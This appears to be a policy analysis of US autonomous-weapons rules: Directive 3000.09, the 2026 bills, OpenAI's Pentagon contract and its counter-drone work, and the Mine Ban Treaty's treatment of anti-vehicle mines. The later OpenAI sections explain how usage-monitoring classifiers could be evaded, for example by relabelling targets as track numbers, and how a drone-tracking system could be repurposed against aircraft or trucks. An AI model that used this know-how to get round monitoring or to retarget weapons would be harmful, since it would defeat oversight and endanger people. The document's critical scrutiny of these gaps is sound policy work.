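The defensive exemption in the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), let supervised weapons select and engage targets in local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version drops that phrase and limits the weapons to materiel targets.

For air defence the change probably made little difference. An automatic battery selects an aircraft, and the aircraft's crew die because they are inside it, so the battery has not selected a human in the sense the drafters seem to have meant. Breaking Defense treats the automatic modes of the Patriot and of Aegis, the Navy's ship-based system, as exempt under both versions. But the older wording raised the question of whether firing at an occupied cockpit amounts to selecting a human, and the newer wording makes that question easier to miss.

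Other changes in 2023 had more practical effect. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new. The older text covered only the "onboard defense" of crewed platforms, and the newer one adds networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the ship or base it protects. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails and no supervisor is on site, the weapon may still fire. That could save a base whose communications the enemy has jammed, but it could also allow a technical fault to cause a fatal mistake.

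The 2023 revision also removed a safeguard. In 2012 the Pentagon required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapons would not start choosing their own targets if communications failed. Without that requirement, a drone can be built to choose its own targets when it loses contact with its pilot. Because that gives it an autonomous mode, it cannot count as semi-autonomous and would normally need review by senior officials, who may approve it.

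### What the bills would do

Most of the bills came from Democrats in the summer of 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the most restrictive and would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would turn much of the directive into law and tighten it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is much shorter and concentrates on lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* relies on design requirements and independent testing.

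In the House, Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, co-sponsored by Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, proposes rules on command responsibility. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote the bill that has advanced furthest. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee based the autonomy provisions of its annual defence bill largely on their bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's.

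| Proposal | Main rule | Words that separate people from objects | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | The Pentagon may not develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons | A "materiel target" may be a military vehicle, vessel, aircraft, uncrewed system or other military object, but not "an individual" | Supervised local defence against materiel targets; interception of surface-to-air missiles; semi-autonomous weapons; non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Congress may approve other weapons for three years |
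| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Identified humans are responsible for each use of force; "intentionally lethal" use needs human oversight or approval; for five years, operators must check targets against a source that is not purely AI | "Intentionally lethal purpose" (undefined) | US missile-defence systems; other defences against missiles, munitions or "other weapons" used against the United States or its forces |
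| Slotkin | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision | "Lethal force" (undefined) | One-year waivers for systems that err no more often than trained humans; other uses must follow the 2023 directive |
| Schiff | Design rules and senior review for AI-enabled autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Materiel targets" (undefined), plus a test of foreseeable death or serious injury to "any person" | The directive's four exemptions, with a limit for populated areas; urgent defences that should not kill or seriously injure anyone |
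| Kelly | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility"; the Pentagon's testing director must certify weapons that can work unsupervised | None | Supervised weapons that intercept "incoming threats" |
| Coons and Reed, in the Senate defence bill (Liang) | Appropriate human judgment and ultimate human responsibility; the 2023 review process becomes law | Those of the directive, if Congress keeps the scope of its review | Weapons that pass the review, or that it exempts |

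The directive only implies that a weapon may attack targets with people inside, but Gillibrand's definition settles the point. It lists "military aircraft" and "unmanned system" separately, so the aircraft presumably have people in them. The exclusion of "an individual" therefore bars a weapon from selecting a person as its target, but doesn't protect people inside something the weapon is allowed to attack.

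Gillibrand's exceptions are narrower than the directive's in other ways. She makes none for defending uncrewed vehicles, so Kallenborn's robot dog would need approval from Congress. Her exception for local defence covers only a specifically defined area or a high-value asset, for a defined period. Even for an exempt weapon, the Secretary of Defense would have to certify the testing and legal review, and notify Congress 30 days before fielding it. A separate section requires a senior official to approve all autonomous weapons, including supervised ones, before operational deployment. The Phalanx would be exempt from her ban but would need the kind of senior approval that the directive does not require for it.

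Her exception for the "interception of surface-to-air missiles" is puzzling. Literally, it covers shooting down missiles fired at aircraft from the ground, but the drafters may have meant interception by surface-to-air missiles, which would be far broader. The exception doesn't require supervision. Neither reading obviously covers the orbital interceptor that Michael and Anthropic argued about, so that weapon would probably need a vote in Congress under her bill, whereas Beyer would exempt it outright as missile defence.

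### Intention, foresight and error rates

Beyer's bill would require human oversight or approval for "intentionally lethal" weapons, but it doesn't define the phrase. The user of a weapon that attacks trucks could claim to have aimed only at the truck. If that claim is accepted, the requirement would not apply to a large class of weapons that predictably kill people. If expected deaths count as intended, it would cover nearly every attack on a crewed vehicle. The Pentagon would probably be the first to decide what the phrase means.

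Schiff's bill avoids this problem with a test based on the weapon's effects. Defences that must act too quickly for a person to approve each shot are exempt from most of the bill, provided that death or serious injury to "any person" is not a reasonably foreseeable consequence. "Any person" includes enemy soldiers and people under the debris, so a gun that stops rockets over the sea would easily pass, but the same gun over a city might not. The clause is poorly drafted. It exempts defences against incoming munitions "or" unmanned aircraft systems, and the layout of the text suggests that drones themselves are exempt. Schiff probably meant defences against drones.

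Elsewhere in the bill, Schiff copies the directive's design-based exemptions but requires senior review of local defences whose engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in a cluttered environment. This addresses the directive's most obvious weakness, that the same weapon is exempt whether it fires over a desert or a suburb. But the limit doesn't cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, so a system protecting a drone in a city would avoid the review that one protecting soldiers there would need. Schiff also restores the 2012 rule about lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

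Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive its limit on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, for up to a year at a time, with renewals. To qualify, the probability of a result "inconsistent with commander intent" must not exceed the documented error rate of trained people doing an equivalent job under equivalent conditions. This gives officials a number to check, which Amodei's phrase "not reliable enough" does not.

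The number could be easy to beat. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, repeat a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. He said that a young soldier who correctly sorted 80 percent of vehicle flash cards into friend or foe might count as ready to be a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms had reached about 98.8 percent accuracy on recognition tasks. Slotkin's requirement for equivalent conditions should rule out this comparison, because flash cards don't reproduce battlefield conditions and nothing suggests that the algorithms took the same test or faced an enemy trying to fool them.

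Her measure also counts errors without weighing their severity. Shooting at a decoy and shooting down an airliner each count as one result the commander did not want. A machine could match the human error rate and still make worse mistakes, or make the same mistake in every battery that runs the same software. Deaths the commander expected, such as a truck driver's or even bystanders', would not count as errors.

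Wesley and Poynton's main argument is that exempting missile defence concedes that some threats move too fast for a person to approve each shot. Once Congress accepts this, they argue, it has to decide which missions need live approval and which a commander can authorise in advance. They suggest more autonomy for attacks on "clearly defined military equipment" in a bounded area, such as a weapon that hunts armoured vehicles for an hour within limits set by a commander. Their argument about missile defence is sound, but it does not support this example. Missile defence is exempt because the defenders have no time for approval, whereas a commander who can plan an hour-long hunt often has time for someone to look at each vehicle. The best case for their proposal is that jamming could prevent someone from checking each vehicle, but it would also prevent anyone from calling the weapon off.

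### A battery fires on a crewed aircraft

Suppose a surface-to-air missile battery is protecting an American air base during a raid. Its operators have switched it to automatic mode and are supervising it. The battery classifies a radar track as an enemy attack aircraft, nobody intervenes, and it fires a missile that kills the two people on board.

The battery qualifies for the directive's exemption in both versions because it is supervised, it is defending a staffed base against a raid, and it has selected an aircraft, not a person. The time condition would be harder to meet if the raid were over and a single aircraft were ten minutes away. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, so one doubtful shot would not cancel it. But the directive separately forbids commanders to use weapons outside the exempt categories without specific approval, so they should not leave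 the battery in automatic mode just for convenience.

Gillibrand's bill would allow the shot if the Secretary had certified the battery and it was operating within its approved area and period, because the bill expressly counts military aircraft as materiel targets. An airliner would not be a materiel target, since the definition covers only military objects. But the exception depends on what the military uses the battery to attack, so firing on an airliner by mistake would probably not make the battery itself illegal.

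How Beyer's bill treats an air-defence battery that fires on an aircraft depends on what else the battery can shoot. The bill exempts a "United States missile defense system" whatever its target, and a Patriot-type battery would probably count as one. If it did, even the duty to identify the responsible commander would not apply when it fired on an aircraft. A battery built only to shoot down aircraft would need the exemption for defences against "other weapons", and it is debatable whether a bomber is a weapon or only carries them. If the battery didn't qualify, the shot would count as intentionally lethal on almost any reading. The operators' supervision would probably count as oversight, but they would also have to check the target against a second source, which is difficult during a raid.

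Slotkin's bill would permit the shot if supervision in automatic mode counts as appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Without a supervisor, the battery would need a waiver.

Schiff would require senior review if the base were near a city, and a long-range battery's engagement zone could include a city some distance away. Otherwise the battery would not need the review. His broader exemption for urgent defences would not cover it, because the crew's deaths are foreseeable. His design rules would therefore apply, and they require a commander who is accountable for the engagement and records of how the system chose its target.

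Kelly makes no distinction between materiel and people, and "incoming threats" describes bombers as well as missiles, so his protection for supervised interceptors covers the battery. But the testing director must certify any weapon "capable of" selecting and engaging targets without human supervision, which arguably includes a battery with an automatic mode even if someone always watches it. The Senate defence bill would require the battery to allow supervision and intervention and to keep records of target selection. If the review process became law with its present scope, the battery would not need senior approval.

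None of these texts would forbid the shot, which is defensible if the target is an enemy bomber, since the crew are combatants. The harder case is a friendly or civilian aircraft that looks like an enemy one on radar. The battery fires at an object either way, so a rule about materiel targets would not prevent the mistake. Some less prominent provisions might help, such as Schiff's certification for cluttered environments and Kelly's proposed register of failures and near misses, which he modelled on aviation safety reporting.

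### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to warn that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked what would protect American troops and the civilians of countries that host them. He also suggested that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target so that an ally would restrict or withdraw American basing rights. A decoy that makes a battery fire on a friendly aircraft would be one such trick, and the battery could be one that the directive already exempts from review.

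Gallego wanted answers by 26 June but had not heard back when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* appeared later that month. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is a poor description of the 2023 text, which sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons and exempts some of them from review. The text requires appropriate human judgment, which can include a decision to switch the weapon on. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

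The rewrite was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new directive since then, or what has happened to the materiel exemption. A new directive would affect the bills differently. Slotkin's bill cites the directive by its 2023 date, so a looser version would not loosen her bill. Beyer's cites the directive "or any successor regulation", so the protection the directive adds to his bill's own rules would change with each rewrite. Gillibrand and Schiff copied the exemption's wording into their bills, so the Pentagon could not change that wording by rewriting the directive.

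Hegseth has meanwhile pressed for faster approval of counter-drone weapons, many of which would fit the exemption. In a memo of 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", which would include a delay over the risk to nearby aircraft (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue under the memo, and Vincent does not connect it to Directive 3000.09.

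The defence bill was the most likely way for any of these limits to become law. The House committee approved a version on 5 June that would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive itself. The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported Kelly's addition to it five days later in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Liang judged the Senate provisions' path through Congress "uncertain", and it is unclear what became of them after the summer. The Senate text gives the Pentagon's testing office much of the work of checking these weapons, but the department had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

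## OpenAI's counter-drone work and its Pentagon contract

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership on counter-materiel work with Anduril, an American weapons company, and presented the work as defence against drones only. On 27 February 2026, the day the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms, OpenAI signed a much broader contract with the Pentagon. That contract permits all lawful uses and ties its limit on autonomous weapons to the government's own rules.

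### Drones only

Anduril's Lattice software gathers data from many sensors so that operators can see what is approaching and respond. According to the press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would explore using OpenAI's models to "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data" and reduce the operators' workload. They planned to train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats. An Anduril spokesperson, quoted in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), said this would give operators "the information they need to make better decisions". In that role the model advises a person, but the companies also wanted to improve the defences' ability to "respond" to threats in real time, which usually means jamming an attacking drone or shooting it down.

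OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use of its technology until January 2024, when it began to allow some military applications. Executives defended the Anduril deal to staff by saying that the work concerned only defensive systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. They added that democratic governments needed the best technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless.

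Employees began objecting on an internal forum within hours, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. Some asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and others pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. Some employees supported the deal.

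The question about crewed aircraft was a good one because the press release listed "legacy manned platforms" beside drones among the aerial threats to American forces, although it confined the joint work to counter-drone systems. Anduril also makes drones that can carry out lethal attacks. The executives' reported answer described the work's purpose, but not how OpenAI would hold Anduril to it.

Little is publicly known about what came of the partnership, but Anduril's own counter-drone business has grown. The US Army chose it in October 2025 to supply counter-drone fire control, the equipment that aims and fires the weapons (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Lattice also featured in a military counter-drone exercise in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*).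 It is unclear whether OpenAI's models were part of either system.

OpenAI has since tried another kind of limit. In February 2026 it was working with two companies that the Pentagon had picked to compete in building voice-controlled software for drone swarms. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no role in operating the swarm or in targeting. This restricts the model's job but not the choice of targets, so the model would translate an order to attack trucks as readily as an order to intercept drones.

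### The condition in the contract

The day after signing the February contract, which covers classified networks, OpenAI published part of its text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." That rule has no exceptions. The contract language further down the same page is weaker:

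- The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.
- The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- Under Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by its date of 25 January 2023, any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment.

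OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March, after heavy criticism. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff "we shouldn't have rushed" the original announcement. The new text concerns only surveillance, and the published weapons clause did not change. The amendment prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. So the Pentagon was willing to accept contract language that describes a forbidden activity instead of referring to its own rules.

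That clause doesn't distinguish people from objects, or crewed objects from empty ones. It restricts a weapon only if some rule outside the contract requires human control of that weapon, and the main such rule is the Pentagon's directive. Under the directive's exemption, someone has to be able to stop a gun that defends an air base, but nobody has to choose its targets. OpenAI's model could therefore pick which drone to shoot without breaching the clause. It could also pick which crewed aircraft to shoot, and employees had asked about crewed aircraft in 2024.

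The clause may permit even more than the exemption does. Once senior officials have approved an unsupervised drone that hunts trucks, department policy no longer requires a human to control each attack, so the clause doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a requirement of human control. The clause would then cover every autonomous weapon, but it would add no requirement to those already in the directive.

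### If the Pentagon changes its policy

OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules in force in early 2026, so a later change in law or policy would not loosen it. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published text does not achieve this. The only date is in the sentence about testing, and they read that sentence as describing the directive, not as promising to keep following that version. Parties who want to lock in today's law normally write a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has published none. They also cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a Supreme Court case about savings banks whose contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes". On their reading, the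 court took those words to include statutes passed later.

Some of Howard and Versweyveld's other precedents are weaker support. In a 1911 case, a company had promised free railway passes for life, Congress outlawed them, and the court refused to enforce the promise. The worry about weapons is the opposite, that a new policy might allow what the old one restricted. Congress loses no power if the Pentagon promises not to use one product in a certain way, even where the law would permit it. OpenAI could therefore have asked for a clause that spelled out a fixed limit. But the published clause refers to "Department policy" with no date, and Howard and Versweyveld's reading is the more natural one.

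President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive. If the new version exempted every weapon aimed at materiel, the truck-hunting drone would no longer need senior review, and OpenAI's limit would change without OpenAI's agreement.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also said that the department can "change its own policies whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed a harsher assessment from Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called the words after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* also concludes that courts would be unlikely to adopt Mulligan's reading.

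Before the Pentagon deal, 96 OpenAI employees signed a letter asking the company to keep refusing demands to use its models for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", Gizmodo reported. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, resigned over the deal. She wrote in a post that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" was a line that "deserved more deliberation" (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026).

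OpenAI answers that the contract is one of several safeguards, which together make it "confident" that its models cannot power autonomous weapons. It also says that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies and that it asked the government to offer every company the same terms.

Other developers offer little to compare with OpenAI. Michael said that Google and xAI both accepted terms allowing "all lawful uses". In 2025 Google dropped its own ban on technologies mainly meant to injure people. xAI and its sister company SpaceX have entered the drone-swarm contest in which OpenAI limits its role to voice commands (The Decoder). Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) notes that Meta also has defence contracts. It is unclear what those contracts provide on autonomous weapons.

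### Keeping the model in the cloud

OpenAI stresses cloud-only deployment more than any other safeguard. It runs the models on servers and does not supply copies for "edge devices", the computers aboard equipment such as drones and aircraft. It argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment".

This is largely right about a drone that hunts trucks after losing its radio link, because the drone could not reach the server, but it is less convincing for weapons that protect a fixed place. An air base has a network connection, so a model on a distant server could receive radar tracks, choose targets and send instructions to a launcher. A large model might be too slow for a Phalanx, which works in the last seconds before impact. But a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs more than a minute to cover three kilometres, which gives a model plenty of time to respond. A server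 could also direct an attack drone whose link still worked, or choose targets before launch for the drone's own software to find.

OpenAI also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), summarising a WIRED article, notes that the armed forces and their contractors were interested in these models because they work offline and users can customise them. Cloud-only deployment does not limit downloaded copies, and OpenAI cannot monitor them.

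### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It would do this partly with classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and partly through staff with security clearances. At the start of March, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to build some of the technical enforcement systems.

The contract documents that the government released in September 2026, after The Intercept sued, leave the extent of this monitoring unclear. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers may work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The February amendments include a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section,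 though the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

Even classifiers with full access would often be unable to tell whether the model was advising a person or "independently" directing a weapon, the distinction on which OpenAI's clause depends. If a user sent the model the speed, height and position of several radar tracks and asked which to engage first, the exchange would look the same to OpenAI whether the answer appeared on an officer's screen or went straight to a launcher. The type of target may be easier to identify, but a user can hide it by replacing "truck" with a track number.

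Engineers on site could learn how the military had connected the system. But their job is to help the military use it, and secrecy rules would restrict whom they could tell about a violation. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that such close integration "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to have set.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier may know little about how the military uses its model. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. A supplier that can't tell whether its model contributed to a strike can't tell whether the intended target was a vehicle, a building or a person.

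OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it, but only after finding out, and possibly after people have died. A model's refusal to carry out a request that breaks the contract would come sooner. Fortune reported that Altman told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something the model had refused to do.

One of the released documents casts doubt on how much the Pentagon would tolerate refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says no active contract with OpenAI contains those words. The February version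 has a section with the same heading, but its text is blacked out. The denials may well be true, but they establish that the Pentagon asked for the phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". She is also troubled that private companies decide on wartime guardrails, which she regards as a state's duty.

### From drones to trucks

A drone-tracking system detects an object, follows it, classifies it, ranks it by threat and assigns a weapon to it. Only the classification step, the sensors and the weapons are specific to drones, so someone would have to change those parts to turn the system against other targets.

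Adapting a counter-drone system to attack crewed aircraft would take the least work. Its radar already tracks them, and its software has to recognise them to avoid attacking them. An engineer might only need to move "helicopter" from the ignore list to the target list, although bringing one down could take a bigger weapon.

Adapting the system to target trucks and people on the ground would be harder, because a radar that scans the sky won't find them reliably. The user would need cameras or other sensors, new training examples and fresh testing. A model trained only on Anduril's drone records would be little use. A general-purpose model would need much less preparation because it can already recognise trucks and people in images. A few lines of instructions may be enough to change what it looks for. The ranking and weapon-assignment software could stay much the same.

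A supplier could make a drones-only limit harder to evade by selling a narrow model that accepts only radar tracks of small, slow aircraft, and by controlling every update. The supplier would still have to rely on the customer's sensors to label the tracks correctly. Under the Pentagon contract, OpenAI instead provides general-purpose models for any lawful purpose, so it has to infer the target from whatever the customer types.

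## Anti-vehicle mines and the scope of the Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines as a class. But some mines meant for tanks will also explode under someone on foot, and governments have disagreed since the treaty's early years about whether it covers those. An anti-vehicle mine is itself a simple autonomous weapon, so anyone drafting a ban on autonomous weapons would face much the same problem if they tried to protect people while permitting attacks on objects.

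### How a person sets off a mine meant for a tank

A mine's fuze detects the target and sets off the explosive. In March 2001 the ICRC invited technical experts to Geneva to review the common types of fuze and assess whether a person could trigger them. Their conclusions appear in the ICRC's *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001).

Many pressure fuzes need a weight of at least 150 kilograms to set them off, but some need only 50, 25 or even 10. Some of the experts strongly recommended 150 kilograms as a minimum. One justification for such a figure started from the lightest military target, a dispatch rider on a motorbike. The soldier and equipment weigh about 75 kilograms and the motorbike 100 to 150, for a total of 175 to 225. A threshold a little below that protects someone walking over the mine, but not a civilian on the same kind of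 motorbike.

The weight that sets off a mine in the field can also differ greatly from the manufacturer's figure. A mine becomes more sensitive if its parts degrade or if someone fits it with a fuze made for an anti-personnel mine. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) lists a Pakistani mine, the P2 Mk 2, that takes 180 to 300 kilograms to set off with its pressure plate in place and 10 kilograms without it.

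A tripwire across a road sets off the mine at a pull of one to four kilograms, which anyone walking into it can easily exert. The experts knew of no specific military purpose for tripwires on anti-vehicle mines. Some mines stand beside the road and fire sideways at passing vehicles. These may use a breakwire, which sets off the mine when something snaps or crushes it, as a footstep can.

Tilt rods are harder to dismiss because armies have a good reason to use them. The rod is a mast that sticks up from the mine and detonates it when pushed over by roughly 20 to 36 degrees. Any part of the vehicle's width can trigger the rod, while a pressure mine works only if a wheel or track passes over it. Rods also work in snow and ice, where battery-powered fuzes have problems. But depending on the model, a push of between 1.5 and 21 kilograms can set one off, with the least force needed at the top of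 the mast, where leverage is greatest. The experts found it difficult to imagine a militarily effective tilt rod that a person could not trigger.

A magnetic fuze measures nearby metal and the change in the magnetic field as a vehicle drives over it. Manufacturers warn people not to approach these mines with metal objects. The experts thought the risk to a passer-by was small in practice, because a fuze sensitive enough to react to someone carrying metal would also go off when a tank drove past the mine instead of over it, wasting an expensive weapon. However, a magnetic fuze would almost certainly react to a civilian car or tractor. Engineers can therefore make mines much better at distinguishing vehicles from pedestrians, especially by combining several sensors, without making them any better at distinguishing an army truck from a farmer's.

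An anti-vehicle mine may also carry an anti-handling device, a second trigger that goes off when someone moves the mine or tries to disarm it. The device is meant to stop enemy soldiers from clearing mines by hand, or at least to slow them down by making them wonder whether a mine has one. Human Rights Watch describes one common design in which a loose metal ball sits inside a metal cage and completes an electrical circuit at any movement of the mine. Other devices work like a mousetrap and go off when someone lifts a weight of as little as 2.25 kilograms.

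The danger is greatest with mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over the ground, because these lie on the surface, often under leaves or debris, where people can knock them by accident. Because a switch detects movement but not the reason for it, the experts struggled to recommend any design that would react to a soldier tampering with a mine but not to a farmer who tripped over it.

### How negotiators arrived at Article 2

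Article 2 of the treaty contains the definitions on which the dispute turns:

- An anti-personnel mine is one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", with the power to "incapacitate, injure or kill one or more persons".
- Mines designed for a vehicle to detonate, "as opposed to a person", may have anti-handling devices. They do not become anti-personnel mines "as a result of being so equipped".
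- A "mine" in general is a munition that sits under, on or near the ground and that either a person or a vehicle sets off.
- An anti-handling device is "intended to protect a mine", forms part of the mine or sits under it, and goes off "when an attempt is made to tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine".

The negotiators could draw on a definition in a 1996 protocol on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states add rules for particular weapons. The protocol defined anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" for a person to set off. The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a table of governments' positions, includes Norway's recollection that some countries wanted the same definition in the new treaty, but that there was strong support at the final negotiations in Oslo for leaving out "primarily".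 Norway concluded that the treaty covers any mine that functions as an anti-personnel mine, whatever its main purpose.

Removing the word "primarily" from the definition probably did less than Norway thought. A mine made mainly for tanks but partly for soldiers would have escaped the 1996 definition, but the 1997 definition covers it. The United Kingdom, which disagreed with Norway about the treaty's scope, accepted this, saying that the treaty prohibits a mine if being set off by a person is "any part of the design purpose". But the removal does not settle whether the treaty covers a mine with a tilt rod that its makers intended only for tanks but that a person can push over.

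The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition that had pushed for the treaty, called the sentence about anti-handling devices "the major weakness in the treaty" because many mines with these devices could kill people in the same way as anti-personnel mines. Negotiators responded by changing the definition of the devices. Stephen Goose, deputy head of the ICBL's delegation in Oslo, wrote the most detailed account of how they did this, which Human Rights Watch attached to its backgrounder.

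On 4 September 1997 a working group discussed a draft copied from the CCW protocol, which covered only devices that react to an attempt to "tamper with" the mine. Britain proposed adding "or otherwise disturb", which would have widened the exemption to mines that explode when somebody merely bumps into them. Norway proposed inserting "intentionally" before "disturb", with support from Canada, Belgium, Chile and Zimbabwe (speaking for the African states). Sweden preferred the British wording. Britain accepted "intentionally" the next day.

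Four days after the working group's discussion, Australia asked the full committee to recognise a clear consensus on several points, including that the treaty prohibits anti-vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines. Goose reports that no delegation objected. This is good evidence for the campaign's interpretation, although Goose was a participant who wanted that result. Silence in a committee is also weaker evidence than a treaty's text, and the negotiators could have written Australia's point into Article 2 but did not.

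The word "intentionally" also achieves only part of what its supporters wanted. If a mine explodes when a shepherd accidentally kicks it, its device reacts to more than intentional disturbance. The device therefore doesn't fit the definition of an anti-handling device, and the mine loses the exemption. But it counts as an anti-personnel mine only if it also meets the first definition, which requires someone to show that it was "designed" for a person to set off.

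The definition is also hard to apply, because no switch can detect intention. Read strictly, it might not describe any real device. Governments have tried to use force as a substitute for intention. Austria and Belgium have said that setting off the devices on certain of their mines takes more force than an unintentional act would produce, and Canada rejects the idea that accidental contact could trigger every anti-handling device. Human Rights Watch complained in 2002 that governments had not published technical details to support such assurances. Force is also only a rough guide to intention, since a plough can jolt a buried mine harder than a soldier would by lifting it carefully.

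### What "designed" means

On the broad interpretation, the treaty bans any mine, including an anti-vehicle mine, that a person can set off by an innocent act. The ICRC argues that if a person can easily detonate a mine, "this is the result of its design," whatever the maker intended or called it. Austria takes the same view. New Zealand warned that governments could otherwise lay excessively sensitive mines and defend doing so by saying they had designed them for vehicles.

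The ICRC adds that the alternative is absurd because it would ban a small charge that blows off a walker's foot but allow a much larger one, set off in the same way, that kills the walker, if its makers intended it for tanks.

The exemption for anti-handling devices gives the broad interpretation some further support. If the treaty already excluded every mine designed for vehicles, it would not need to specify that vehicle mines remain excluded when fitted with a device that reacts to people. The drafters may have added the exemption only as a precaution, but it suggests they thought a mine's response to people could affect whether the treaty covers it. The ICBL also points out that the exemption covers only devices that protect the mine. A tripwire or tilt rod is the main fuze, so the exemption does not apply to it.

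France and the United Kingdom defended the narrow interpretation. France argued that Article 2 covers mines designed to explode because of a person and therefore excludes those designed for vehicles. In its view, defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design "runs counter to the provisions of international law". The United Kingdom objected that "designed to" does not mean "capable of", since otherwise the treaty might ban every mine, and perhaps every munition, that a person could set off in some rare circumstance. It rejected "function as" as vague. The Czech Republic similarly said that contact with a person can activate every mine.

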